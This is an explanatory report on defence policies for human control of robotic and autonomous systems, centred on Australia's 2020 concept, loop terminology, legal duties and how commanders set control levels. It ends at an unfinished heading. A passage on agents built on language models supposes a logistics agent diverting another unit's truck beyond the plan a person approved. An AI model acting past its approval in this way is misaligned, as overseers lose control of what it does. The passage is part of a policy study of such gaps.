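# National defence policies on human control of robotic and autonomous systems, with Australia as a case study

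## What defence documents mean by autonomy and human control

Armed forces use a growing range of machines that work at a distance from their operators, take over part of the operators' thinking, or both. Examples include bomb-disposal robots, air defences that fire on incoming missiles, and munitions that circle over an area until their sensors detect a target. Military planners call these machines robotic and autonomous systems. Since 2012, when the United States issued a directive on autonomy in weapons, defence ministries in several countries have set out in writing how people are to control them. The ministries use different terms, and some of the documents they have published are not binding.

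Enemy jamming might cut the radio link between an armed drone and its operator seconds before the drone attacks a vehicle. The drone could then break off, strike the vehicle the operator had already picked out, or search the area for anything that matches a stored description and strike that. No one can control the drone any more, so someone must have decided beforehand what it would do: the engineers who wrote its software, the ministry that set the rules for its design, or the commander who chose a setting before launch.

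Defence policy or existing weapons provide an example of each of these outcomes. The Australian Defence Force's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020) describes an imaginary aircraft that holds its fire when the link fails, because a person can no longer approve the attack. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from picking new targets after losing contact, but allowed them to pursue a target an operator had already selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, could pursue a selected target after losing contact, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security commentary. The commentary also describes a Russian munition, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator.

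### Remote operation, automation and autonomy

In remote operation, a person controls every function from a distance, as with a bomb-disposal robot. In automation, the machine follows fixed rules, so the same signal always brings the same response. Some air defence systems have an automated self-defence mode that, once switched on, fires at whatever meets preset criteria unless an operator overrides it. In autonomy in the strict sense, the operator supplies a goal and the machine works out the steps. Because the machine relies on probabilities and may learn from new data, it can respond differently to the same scene on different days.

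Strict autonomy is rare. Vine doubted in 2020 that a fully autonomous system existed, and Robert Hunjet of the Defence Science and Technology Group, Australia's military research agency, has said that Australian forces had not yet fielded "true autonomy".

Lawyers use the word "autonomous" more loosely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Such a weapon needs a sensor and a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. It does not need artificial intelligence, and the definition includes landmines. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023),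 the directive that replaced the 2012 text, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words but does not apply to mines. A government's claim to have no autonomous weapons therefore means little unless readers know which definition it is using.

In any of these senses, "autonomous" describes functions better than whole machines. Vine's imaginary aircraft takes off and lands under a person's supervision. During its mission it flies itself and chooses where to go to meet the goals it has been given. Its sensors classify what they detect with the help of an intelligence database, and an operator can correct the result. The sensor system learns as data accumulate, but it limits its learning if the link fails, so that unchecked errors do not bias it. Before an attack, the aircraft readies its weapons and waits for a person. Labelling the whole aircraft "autonomous" or "remotely piloted" would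 not show whether a person controls the attack, which is what most people want to know. The ICRC also distinguishes by function. It does not class a weapon as an autonomous weapon merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined.

The classification also depends on how a weapon is used, not just on how it is engineered. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and run a whole mission unaided. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If the drone's owners changed that procedure, the same drone could count as an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

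### Loops and standards

Military writers often describe a human's part in a function in terms of a "loop", the cycle of steps from sensing to action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete its task until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it completes the task unless a person steps in to stop or change it. Vine, whose scale of four levels begins with full human control, adds a human who starts the loop by setting the limits and launching the system, which then needs no further human action. If the operator is distracted, killed or cut off by jamming, an attack still goes ahead with a human on the loop, but not with a human in the loop.

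Terms such as "in the loop" mislead unless the writer specifies which loop they mean. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on the ethics of military AI, makes this point and adds that human involvement can change during an operation. A commander who approves a list of targets the night before is in the planning loop, but may have no part in the loop that ends with a shot. British policy promises that weapons "will always be under human control", but what this means in practice depends largely on where that control starts and ends.

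Three other standards are broader than the loop terms. Many states and campaigners want international law to require "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. The ICRC's November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), still uses this standard and calls on states to act now to preserve such control. The United States instead requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Britain uses "context-appropriate human involvement", meaning that the kind and degree of involvement depend on the weapon and the setting.

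The choice between "control" and "judgement" matters more than the adjectives attached to them. Control suggests a continuing ability to direct the weapon, whereas judgement can be exercised entirely before launch. A commander may weigh the evidence carefully, release the weapon, and have no influence over it afterwards. Just Security notes that the American standard does not require constant control. In 2016, US diplomats at the United Nations defended the standard's vagueness on the ground that the right level of judgement changes with the environment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) takes a position between the two, basing policy on meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". A designer could not determine from any of these phrases alone whether a jammed drone may continue its mission.

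### Which documents bind, and whom

A concept is an idea for designing future forces. Australian planners write one to describe how the force might work, test the idea in experiments, and use the results to justify spending. Doctrine is the settled teaching on how forces fight. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF Concept for Command and Control of the Future Force* calls existing doctrine a product of the country's military experience. Because doctrine is based on the past, it easily falls behind new machines. Vine turned to the ADF concept because current doctrine contained too little about robotic systems.

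A directive, or a policy of equivalent rank, is an internal order of a defence ministry. The US directive applies to the military departments, the combatant commands and the rest of the Department of Defense, and covers weapons from design to use. Such an order does not bind other countries, and the ministry that issued it can rewrite it. The United States replaced its 2012 directive in 2023, and in 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update it again within 90 days.

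Rules of engagement are orders for a particular operation that tell forces when, and against whom, they may use force. On Vine's aircraft, an attack needs both a check against these rules and a person's approval. Law takes precedence over both. Domestic law binds soldiers and ministers. A treaty binds the states that have joined it, and no government can amend it alone. Customary law, which develops from the practice of states, binds even states that have signed no treaty.

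How binding these documents are depends largely on words such as "must" and "should". The UK Ministry of Defence defines "must" as marking a compulsory requirement and "should" as marking good practice that staff are to consider and apply as far as possible. For example, the official in charge of AI training must consult the organisation's senior officer for responsible AI, while staff should take basic AI courses. Even compulsory requirements allow some leeway, because a cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "ideal end state" and asks teams that cannot yet meet a requirement to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

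The word "will" is less binding in a concept than in a directive. American officials are giving an instruction when they write that weapons "will be designed" to allow human judgement, whereas Vine is proposing a plan when he writes that Defence "will" employ machines in human commanded teams (people and machines working together under a human commander). His example of an aircraft that holds its fire illustrates settings a commander could choose, but it does not oblige any real Australian drone to do the same. The American directive of 2023 comes closer to a binding answer. It requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, or else to end the attack or obtain further input from an operator. Whether a drone that strikes its chosen vehicle after losing contact has complied still depends on what the operator intended.

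### Three duties under the law of armed conflict

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to AI as it does to every other means of fighting, and that humans stay legally responsible for decisions to use force.

Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected, and so are civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting. If enemy troops have taken over some utility trucks and a commander sends a weapon to strike trucks of that shape, a similar truck full of fleeing civilians could trigger the weapon.

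Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike on a radar may be lawful when the street beside it is empty but unlawful an hour later, when the street is full of people.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, so far as feasible, to spare civilians. They include verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. In the ICRC's reading, the law may require a commander to use, where feasible, a weapon that lets a person cancel the strike instead of one too fast for anyone to stop.

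All three duties require a judgement about a particular target at a particular moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. That is possible only within tight limits on targets, area and time. The ICRC wants a new treaty to impose such limits, and acknowledges that states disagree about how many of them existing law already requires. Vine suggests that machines may one day comply with the law better than human operators do, and that states would then have a duty to prefer them. But the ICRC claims that people must make the legal judgement however well a machine performs, and Vine's forecast does not address that claim.

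### Why forces want autonomy, and what critics fear

One motive for autonomy is numbers. A country like Australia has a small force of large, expensive ships, aircraft and vehicles, so losing one is a serious blow. Vine proposes many small, cheap machines, with one operator guiding a whole swarm. He acknowledges that this assumes industry can make such systems smaller and cheaper, which probably limits each to a single role. Another motive is speed, since some future attacks may leave people no time to understand what is happening and compare their options.

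Jamming is a third reason for autonomy, as the war in Ukraine has shown. Just Security recounts that in Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets, but their drones could adjust course after losing the signal. A fourth reason is to protect a force's own people. An uncrewed armoured vehicle can go where a commander would not risk soldiers, and a factory can replace it sooner than an army can train a new crew.

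The same features worry critics. Machines make mistakes, and mistakes are more likely in war because opponents try to deceive sensors and corrupt data. Testing helps less than it does with older equipment. Vine notes that current methods suit systems that always respond in the same way, whereas a learning system may respond differently once its data change. Speed adds to the risk if it leaves people no time to intervene. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on limits for autonomous weapons, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that forces may have to run these systems at human speed. Commanders who acquired them to act faster than the enemy will find that limit hard to accept.

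Accountability is a separate concern. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of a gap in which legal and moral responsibility diverge. The ICRC's position is that whoever plans, orders or carries out an attack remains legally accountable for it. This position is hardest to accept when that person could not have foreseen what the weapon did.

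Better engineering might reduce both problems, but it would not address the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person at all, even if it never hit the wrong target. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, which summarises an ICRC meeting, lists the grounds for this objection as the loss of human agency, the loss of human dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. Vine accepts that such purely moral objections exist, but weighs them against the ethics of sending people into dangers that a machine could face instead. His argument is strong for bomb disposal but weaker for a weapon that selects human targets, because protecting one side's soldiers does not answer the objection to how the other side's soldiers are killed.

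## How the Australian concept sorts machines and levels of control

Squadron Leader Robert Vine, an officer in the Australian Defence Force's Force Exploration Branch, spent about a year writing the *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*. He had an outline by October 2019, revised it after three workshops, and circulated a draft for experiments in August 2020. Vice Admiral David Johnston, the Vice Chief of the Defence Force, approved the first version that November.

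The branch also asked outsiders for submissions on robotic systems in 2040, and three military blogs published replies over three months in 2020. The Williams Foundation (2020), an Australian defence think tank, summarised them. Their topics ranged from drone swarms and robotic medical evacuation to the legal and ethical case for human control of autonomous weapons.

The Defence Science and Technology Group tested the concept, partly by "red teaming" it, or looking for weaknesses as an opponent would. Vine cites the red team's report when discussing trust, data security and manufacturing, but never to support his classification of machines. He based the classification on published sources, including a NATO book, and on his own judgement.

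The military problem the concept addresses is how Australia's future force can gain an advantage from robotic and autonomous systems and counter an enemy's. Vine proposes to gain the advantage by putting the machines in human-commanded teams, and to counter an enemy's machines by deceiving or jamming them, corrupting their data, or destroying them.

Both answers are meant for people who plan forces and buy equipment. Defense.info's *ADF Concept for Future Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short summary by the Vice Chief, also lists industry and research institutions among the intended readers. Vine's firmest instructions concern equipment proposals. Machines "must" work within human commanded teams and be able to operate with multiple levels of human control, but only "should" increase efficiency or reduce risk to personnel. These requirements do not specify which level an officer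 should choose on operations.

Much of the vocabulary came from the Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2018), which described automatic, autonomic and fully autonomous machines. Army planners expected robotic technology to improve existing equipment first, then work alongside it, and eventually replace some of it. Vine extended this sequence to the whole defence force. The planners warned that calling a vehicle or aircraft "autonomous" is misleading unless all of its parts are. They suggested considering how much human input a machine needs, how much discretion it has, and which part of it is automated. The first two correspond to the axes of Vine's diagram. The diagram omits the third, which causes some of the problems described below.

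### Two axes and four categories

Vine's vertical axis, the "technical context", describes how a machine decides what to do. It starts with remotely operated machines, then pre-programmed ones. With task-based reasoning, a person defines a task and the machine carries it out using information and guidelines it already holds. With goal-based reasoning, a person defines only the goal and the machine works out how to achieve it.

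The horizontal axis, the "control context", describes what people do while the machine operates. It runs from full human control, in which a person controls every function, to a human in the loop, then a human on the loop, and finally a human who starts the loop.

Four categories of machine result. The table combines the definitions in Annex B, the concept's glossary, with examples from one of Vine's diagrams.

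| Category | Technical level | How the machine acts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | Remotely operated | A person operates it from a distance, and it can do little without them | Bomb disposal robot |
| Automatic | Pre-programmed | It responds to stimuli by fixed rules | Mine, automated air defence, autopilot |
| Autonomic | Task-based reasoning | It carries out a task that a person has defined, within set guidelines, and responds according to probabilities | Tesla Autopilot, Roomba vacuum cleaner, photo tagging, fraud detection |
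| Autonomous | Goal-based reasoning | It works out how to achieve a goal that a person has defined, and can change its method | AlphaZero |

The categories follow the technical axis almost exactly, and only the remote category also fixes the level of human control. An automatic or autonomic machine may finish its work alone or involve a person, so readers need to know its control level as well as its category.

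Vine explains some of the examples in enough detail to show both the type of machine and the level of human control. A person controls everything the bomb disposal robot does, in real time. The self-defence mode of some air defence systems is automatic, and it has a human on the loop because an operator can override it. The photo-tagging function on some social media sites compares faces with those already identified. An operator can correct a wrong match, and new pictures improve later matches, so the function is autonomic with a human on the loop.

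Vine was less sure about the autonomous category. The closest example he could find was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play games such as chess and Go from only their rules. Within four hours it played at a high level and found strategies that human players had not considered. But board games are orderly and both players can see the whole board, conditions that rarely hold on a battlefield. Vine also cautioned that all his placements were his own opinion and should not be treated as authoritative.

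### What separating the axes achieves

A simple machine can operate with less human supervision than a sophisticated one. A mine's trigger is about as simple as a weapon's mechanism can be, yet nobody supervises the mine once it has been laid. Vine's imaginary aircraft, by contrast, chooses its own route but waits for a person before it attacks.

The American defence analyst Scharre makes the same separation in *The Opportunity and Challenge of Autonomous Systems*, the NATO chapter from which Vine took his definition of autonomy. Scharre treats the relationship between human and machine as independent of the sophistication of the machine's decisions, so more sophisticated reasoning does not by itself transfer control from people to the machine.

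The two axes also divide the work between engineers and commanders. *Shaping the Way Ahead for Robotic and Autonomous Systems and ADF* (Laird, 2021) reports that Commodore Michael Turner, then head of force exploration, described them at a seminar in April 2021 as how the systems work and how people use them. In practice engineers influence both, because a commander cannot put a human in the loop if the machine has no way to request approval. This is probably why Vine requires machines to be able to work at several levels of control, and why the requirement matters more at the design stage than his diagram suggests.

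Other Australian writers have used a single scale. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), an Army-funded study of officers' attitudes to automation, places autonomy on one spectrum according to how much human direction or supervision a system needs. This was enough for a study of attitudes, but the spectrum could not distinguish a mine from a learning system that nobody supervises.

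The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0* (2022) says it adopts the concept's approach, but it merges the two axes into one scale. Automatic systems have a human in the loop, autonomic systems have a human on the loop, and autonomous systems have a human who starts the loop. This scale has no place for a mine, which is automatic and unsupervised, or for the air defence example, which is automatic with a human on the loop under Vine's definitions. The strategy also describes the human's role in automatic systems as "monitor-intervene", which is what Vine means by being on the loop.

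The difference matters when buying machines, because on the Army's ladder a more capable machine appears to mean less human control, whereas a buyer using Vine's diagram can choose the capability and leave the level of control open.

### Where the definitions blur

"Autonomic" and "autonomous" are the hardest categories to tell apart. In principle, a person gives an autonomic machine a task to perform and an autonomous machine a goal to achieve, but many instructions could be either. A person who tells a robot to "clean this floor" sees the order as a task, but a robot that plans its own path across the room is arguably working towards a goal.

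An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, used the Roomba vacuum cleaner to criticise the Army's 2018 categories. The Roomba needs little human attention and copes well with a changing room, but it does so by applying standard rules. The article argued that the Army had specified too much about how a machine achieves autonomy and too little about the tasks it takes over. It proposed an alternative adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation, which set out how tasks pass between driver and vehicle.

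Vine, who lists the article among his references, kept the Army's terms, added the control axis, and placed the Roomba in the autonomic category. His own definitions would make it automatic if The Cove's account of the machine is right. The same uncertainty could arise over a munition that combines fixed rules with a learned image recogniser, where it could cause harm.

The distinction affects testing. Vine writes that people can define and verify the algorithm, or procedure, that an autonomic system follows, although changes in the data may alter the results. With an autonomous system, they can confirm the goal, but the method may change or be impossible to understand.

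Modern machine learning undermines this contrast. Vine treats image recognition as autonomic, but The Cove notes that it typically relies on tens of millions of parameters, numbers that the system adjusts during training, and that people struggle to work out how it reaches its outputs. Testers cannot check such a system by reading through its procedure, so its method may be as opaque as Vine expected an autonomous system's to be.

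Annex B also gives "autonomous system" two meanings. As a category, the term covers only machines that determine how to achieve a goal. The entry for "autonomy", which Vine took from Scharre, covers any machine that performs a function on its own once someone has activated it. A mine is therefore autonomous under that entry but automatic under the categories. Vine's doubt that autonomous systems existed in 2020 makes sense only for the first, narrower meaning.

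The boundaries between the control levels are also imprecise. A person may intervene when a human is on the loop, and the machine needs no further human action when a human starts the loop. Both descriptions fit an air defence gun that will fire unless its operator presses a stop button. Scharre avoids the overlap by reserving his equivalent term, "human out of the loop", for machines that people cannot stop. Vine probably meant the same, but he did not include it in the definition.

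Vine's phrase "human starts the loop" also emphasises the person who set the limits, whereas the Australian Army's 2018 phrase, a human "off the loop", emphasised the person's absence. The machine may behave identically in both cases. In the main text, Vine adds that such a machine operates within an ethical framework that meets Australia's legal obligations. He leaves this condition out of the glossary definition in Annex B, so anyone who copies only that definition will miss it.

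### One machine, several positions

Few machines fit a single category. Laird's account of Turner's talk gives Aegis, a combat system that warships use against aircraft and missiles, as an example of an autonomic system. Vine places the self-defence modes of air defence systems in the automatic category. The two classifications may be compatible, since Aegis does far more than fire in self-defence, but only if the label applies to a particular mode rather than to the whole system.

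Vine recognises this when he plots the functions of his imaginary aircraft separately, but elsewhere he returns to labelling whole aircraft. In his example of future air combat, an "automatic wingman" first adds sensors and weapons to the force, then evolves into an autonomic aircraft for high-risk areas. Autonomous systems later replace today's fighters. This is a convenient way to describe a purchasing plan, but it leaves unclear whether any of these aircraft would need a person's approval to attack.

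Under the Australian Army's 2022 strategy, a platform is fully autonomous only when all its subsystems are autonomous and an autonomous supervisory system controls them. A car that parks itself does not qualify, because it would also have to decide when to park. The rule prevents exaggerated claims about driver aids, but it works badly for weapons, because a drone that found and attacked targets unaided would not count as fully autonomous if a person had to land it.

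The level of human control over a machine can also change during a mission. Vine warns Australian forces that attacking an enemy machine's control link might switch the machine to a mode that is harder to counter. For instance, jamming could turn a supervised machine into an unsupervised one.

Labelling each function separately would still not show how important it is. Scharre gives autonomy a third dimension, the type of decision or task that people hand over. He compares a mine with a toaster. Both work by simple mechanical switches and leave humans out of the loop once activated, but their risks are radically different. They would occupy the same place on Vine's two axes. Photo tagging and military target recognition could also share a position, although a mistake in target recognition may kill someone. Vine leaves the assessment of risk to the commander who chooses the level of control,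 so his diagram does not show how dangerous a system is.

### Agents that plan from goals

The autonomous category, once nearly empty, now includes AI agents built on large language models. These agents can take a goal in ordinary language, divide it into steps, use other software to carry them out, and change the plan when a step fails. They match Annex B's definition and work in far less orderly settings than a chessboard. Vine's doubt about whether such systems existed is now out of date, but his category for them still works well.

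He also included software that has no physical body. Annex B defines a software agent, or "bot", as a system authorised to carry out non-physical tasks on a person's behalf. In one of his examples, a commander gives goals to a decision-support system, which proposes courses of action and assesses their risks. Planning staff adjust the proposals and then authorise the system to issue orders. In the diagram's terms, this is goal-based reasoning with a human in the loop.

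The control axis fits agents less well, because Vine defines each level by reference to a task that someone starts and the machine completes, but an agent creates its own tasks. Vine imagines a logistics system whose goal is to minimise equipment downtime. It might order parts, divert a truck from another unit and rearrange the repair schedule. If a person approves the whole plan in the morning, there is a human in the loop for the plan. If the truck breaks down at noon and the agent diverts another, that approval may no longer cover what the agent is doing.

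Requiring approval for every step would close the gap, but the agent would lose much of the speed that made it attractive. It would be more workable to let the agent reorder parts freely but require approval before it takes another unit's truck. To write that rule, planners would have to list the agent's possible actions and decide which are important enough to need a person's approval. Neither of Vine's axes records that information.

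## How commanders set the level of control in human commanded teams

Vine's diagram does not show how dangerous a machine is, so someone has to judge that before each use. In his concept, a commander weighs what the machine can do against what might go wrong, then decides how closely people will supervise it. Vine builds the concept around the phrase "human commanded teams" but never defines it, even in the glossary, which has entries for swarming and bots. Its meaning depends on what a commander does, and Vine took his account of that from an earlier document he had helped to write.

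### Command stays with people, control can move

The Australian Defence Force completed its concept for command and control in May 2019. Vine wrote it with Kate Goodridge-Griffiths and Dafydd Jones. The concept is for operations after 2035, when they expected forces to have more data than staff could absorb, less time to decide, and communications that enemies would attack. If one headquarters made every decision, an enemy could jam it, deceive it or overwhelm it with information, and the whole force would lose direction. Their solution was "Hierarchical Command – Agile Control".

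The paper defines command as the authority, lawfully held through rank or appointment, to determine what subordinate forces are to achieve, and control as coordinating forces towards that result. Government decides why an operation should happen, commanders decide what it should achieve, and controllers decide how to achieve it. Controllers do not have to be commanders. Examples include brigade staff officers and the air battle managers who direct aircraft, and a footnote adds that a controller may be a machine.

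Control can move during an operation without changing who is in command. In one example, a mobile operations centre directs the ships, aircraft and radars that defend an area against missiles. If the force loses the centre, the remaining units coordinate among themselves. If missiles threaten a group of ships, the destroyer with the best view of the attack takes control. Making command equally mobile was considered but rejected because it would weaken unity and clarity of command.

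Separating command from control also lets the defence force have one policy for machines that control and another for machines that command. The Australian Defence Force concept gives the example of the electromagnetic spectrum, where an enemy's machines may act too fast for people to match. A commander would tell a machine what to achieve there, set its priorities, and list the actions it may and may not take, and the machine would work out the rest. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* also argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command, and warns that many commanders will find this a huge change of outlook.

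Two reasons were given for keeping machines out of command. The first is that a human chain of command makes someone accountable to a lawful authority for the use of force. The second is that decision-support software alone cannot match the creative thinking of a commander and staff. Better software could remove the objection about creativity but not the one about accountability, which concerns who answers for a decision, however good it is.

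Some of their evidence for hierarchy is weaker now that the Taliban have taken Kabul, in August 2021. They argued that loosely organised groups such as the Taliban win battles but fail in the end, partly because communities reject fighters who are not held to account for atrocities.

The doctrine that followed, the Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), did not adopt the new definition of control. It still defines control as an authority that a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. It states that machines may replace some human functions in networks but can never fully replace human input. It also calls for procedures to detect machine errors and avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a computer proposes. Under this doctrine, a machine can help a commander exercise control but cannot hold that authority itself. Vine's concept therefore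 relies on a division between command and control that is absent from the Australian Defence Force's main text on command.

### Choosing a level

A commander's decision about the level of control starts with the machine's technical limits. Vine notes that designers decide which levels of autonomy to enable, so a commander can choose only from the settings they provide. The machine's data also limit the choice. Vine warns that a system without data representative of its surroundings will not produce relevant results, and gives the civilian example of sentencing software that was biased against certain ethnic groups because the past sentences it used had been harsher on them.

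Technical advisers then have to explain these limits to the commander. Vine writes that commanders "must" receive enough information to make a risk-based decision that complies with the law of armed conflict. Advisers should tell them how the machine carries out its mission and what the risks are, and can suggest controls that reduce the risks without giving up the mission. Explaining an autonomous system will be hard when nobody fully understands its method. An adviser could still report how often the machine failed in trials and in what conditions, which would be useful but would give commanders less understanding than Vine says they need.

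The commander next considers the mission and its location. Suppose an aircraft is searching for enemy patrol boats. A classification error might waste an hour on an empty stretch of sea but could kill a crew in a harbour full of fishing boats, so there the commander has good reason to have a person review the aircraft's classification before any attack. Urgency is a reason for less human control. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and the ship could be lost if they had to wait for approval.

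Vine expects the commander to balance these considerations against an acceptable level of risk, but he gives no scale for measuring it. He also does not say how senior an officer must be to choose the loosest setting, or whether anyone has to confirm the choice. Two careful commanders with the same advice could choose different levels and both follow the concept. Vine allows this flexibility deliberately because he thinks the method of control has to suit the particular machine, mission and environment. But it makes the outcome depend heavily on the quality of the advice and the commander's willingness to accept risk.

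The commander then sets a level for each function and remains responsible for what follows. Under Australian Defence Force doctrine, commanders who delegate authority are still accountable for the mission and for the lives of their subordinates. They answer for events under their command even if they did not know about them, played no part and were not at fault. Criminal responsibility for a subordinate's war crime is narrower. According to the doctrine's summary of Australian law, the commander must have known or been reckless about the crime and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or report it. This rule fits soldiers better than machines because a machine cannot commit a crime. An investigation would probably have to focus on the commander's own decision to use the machine.

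Vine also wants Defence to be able to trace decisions by people and machines, and the reasons for them, so that it can correct mistakes. Such records would help an investigator tell whether the commander chose the wrong level of control or the machine did not behave as the advisers had said it would.

A 2026 article on The Cove describes a case in which an ally's AI model recommends a target and the commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty seconds for the legal officer's advice. According to the article, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify the standard the commander must meet. The article suggests that units write their own procedures in the meantime. In one suggested procedure, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any doubts about its data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising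 the strike. A short routine like this could stop a commander from approving a strike by reflex, but it could not replace the technical advice that Vine describes, which has to come well before the ninety seconds begin.

### The imaginary aircraft

Vine's imaginary aircraft shows how a commander could give each function its own level.

| Function | While the link works | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|
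| Take-off and landing | A person supervises | Not stated |
| Flight during the mission | The aircraft chooses where to go to meet its goals | Not stated |
| Target identification | The sensors classify targets, and an operator can correct them | The system limits its learning |
| Attack | The aircraft readies its weapons and waits for a person's approval | The aircraft does not attack |

Most of these settings match one of the four levels. A person is on the loop for take-off and landing, in the loop for an attack, and needed only to start the flight itself. Target identification is less clear. Vine first writes that an operator may adjust the system's classifications, which suggests a person on the loop, but then refers to an operator "confirming" them, which suggests a person in the loop. The difference would matter when the operator is busy, because if not responding counts as agreement,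 a mistake the operator overlooks will go uncorrected.

The rule on learning is meant to stop mistakes from building up. If the aircraft logged a fishing boat as a patrol boat while nobody could correct it, and then learned from that entry, it would become more likely to repeat the error. Vine says the system "will limit" its learning but does not specify how much may continue.

The rule on attack is simpler, but it applies only when a lost link prevents approval. If a person approves the attack and the link fails a moment later, Vine's description does not require the aircraft to hold its fire, even if a civilian boat has since come alongside the target. Vine does not explain how anyone could cancel an attack after approving it, and it is unclear whether the aircraft or the person checks that the attack meets the rules of engagement. An engineer would have to settle both points before building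 the aircraft.

The functions also affect one another. The aircraft chooses its own position, which determines what its sensors can see and therefore which targets reach the operator. The operator can choose only from the targets the aircraft has found and classified. Withholding approval can still prevent a wrongful strike on a target the operator sees, but the approval step does not show the operator the boats the aircraft missed or the civilians just outside its field of view.

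The lost-link rule also has a military disadvantage, because an enemy who can jam the aircraft can stop it from attacking. Under Australian Defence Force doctrine, commanders should assume that communications will fail during operations, so lost links would not be rare. Vine himself recommends disrupting the links to enemy machines. If jamming kept stopping attacks, a commander would be tempted to choose a looser setting, which the concept allows.

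### What machines must do and what they should do

Vine ends with two lists for the people who plan and buy equipment, one of seven capability principles and one of eleven characteristics that machines should have.

| List | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Capability principles | Work within human commanded teams | Suit specific roles; increase efficiency; increase mass; help forces make better decisions than the enemy; reduce risk to personnel and non-combatants; be countered by deception, jamming, information warfare and destruction |
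| Characteristics | Operate at several levels of human control; make assessments that help people obey humanitarian law | Show reasons for actions or recommendations; use swarm intelligence; process and share information; analyse complex environments; generate and analyse courses of action; help people understand complex environments; combine with human thinking in decisions; support or take over high-risk tasks; make the force more resilient |

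The principles are worded more firmly than the characteristics. Equipment options "are to conform" to the principles, but Vine says capabilities "should be designed with" the characteristics. Because of that "should", a strict reader could treat even the two "musts" among the characteristics as strong advice, although Vine probably meant more than that.

The requirement for several levels of control does not specify which levels. A drone could meet it by offering only a person on the loop and a person who starts the loop, but then no commander could make the drone wait for approval before attacking. If Australia wanted every armed machine to have the approval step that Vine gave his aircraft, it would have to require that step elsewhere.

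As worded, the requirement to help with humanitarian law applies to every machine, including a robot that fetches spare parts. It makes more sense for weapons and for systems that help choose targets. Vine gives the example of a building that forces have identified as a target. A machine with weeks of stored data might find that non-combatants have been hiding there, which human analysts could have missed because they had too much data to process. The required assessments are meant to assist people, so a person still makes the legal judgement.

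Machines "should" be able to explain their actions, but this is not a requirement. That is realistic for autonomous systems, but it fits poorly with the commander's duty to choose a level of control. A machine that could not explain any of its actions might meet the requirements in both lists, and its commander would still have to judge how far to rely on it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and confidence

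Vine defines trust as a firm belief in the reliability, truth or ability of someone or something. People who distrust a good machine will not use it, and those who expect too much of a poor one will use it where it fails. Vine wants trust to be well founded, which takes evidence about the machine and experience among its users.

The evidence concerns trustworthiness, which a machine demonstrates by producing valid results consistently across a range of scenarios. Trustworthiness comes in degrees and depends on the situation. The sensors on a patrol aircraft might be trustworthy over open water but not in a crowded harbour. Commanders and operators gain confidence through training, exercises and operations, as they learn a machine's strengths and how to work around its weaknesses. Vine expects confidence to vary across the workforce, with some people struggling to gain it because they cannot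 see how a machine works and others having too much because they have never seen it fail.

Under current testing, a system is either trusted or not. Testers give it a set of inputs and confirm that it behaves as designed. This is enough for a machine with fixed rules, but not for one that keeps learning. For example, a target classifier might pass its tests in March and then learn from thousands of new images. By June it may respond differently to the same picture, so the March result no longer shows how it will behave.

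Vine's response is that Defence should verify algorithms and data before, during and after operations, and train machines alongside people in realistic exercises. He also suggests building trust on relatively simple systems before moving to more autonomous ones. This is a sensible way to teach people to work with machines, but it carries a risk, because experience with a fixed-rule machine teaches people to expect consistency, which is the wrong expectation for a machine that learns. Vine leaves the new test methods to further research. Until those methods exist, technical advisers will have less information to give the commanders who depend on them.

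According to Laird, when Commodore Turner presented the concept he said, "Autonomous systems create the greatest challenge for trust."

Mark McCallum argues in The Forge's *Autonomous systems, Auftragstaktik and governance* (2019) that part of the difficulty is organisational. *Auftragstaktik* is the German term for mission command, in which superiors state what they want and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. This requires trust, which McCallum points out that forces build deliberately. Recruiting standards, training and regular tests give commanders grounds to expect a certain performance from their people. In military aviation, engineers govern the aircraft while a separate operational system governs the crew. A machine that learns in service falls between the two, because it is a piece of equipment whose behaviour changes with experience, like a pilot's.

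McCallum proposes new authorities to approve the data for training and testing such machines, and suggests that the machines may need regular requalification. This is more concrete than anything Vine offers, and commanders could use the qualifications. For example, an aircraft might be currently qualified for open water but not for harbours. McCallum still doubts that people who happily let software order a pizza will trust it when their lives or legal liability are at stake.

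### What "human commanded" promises
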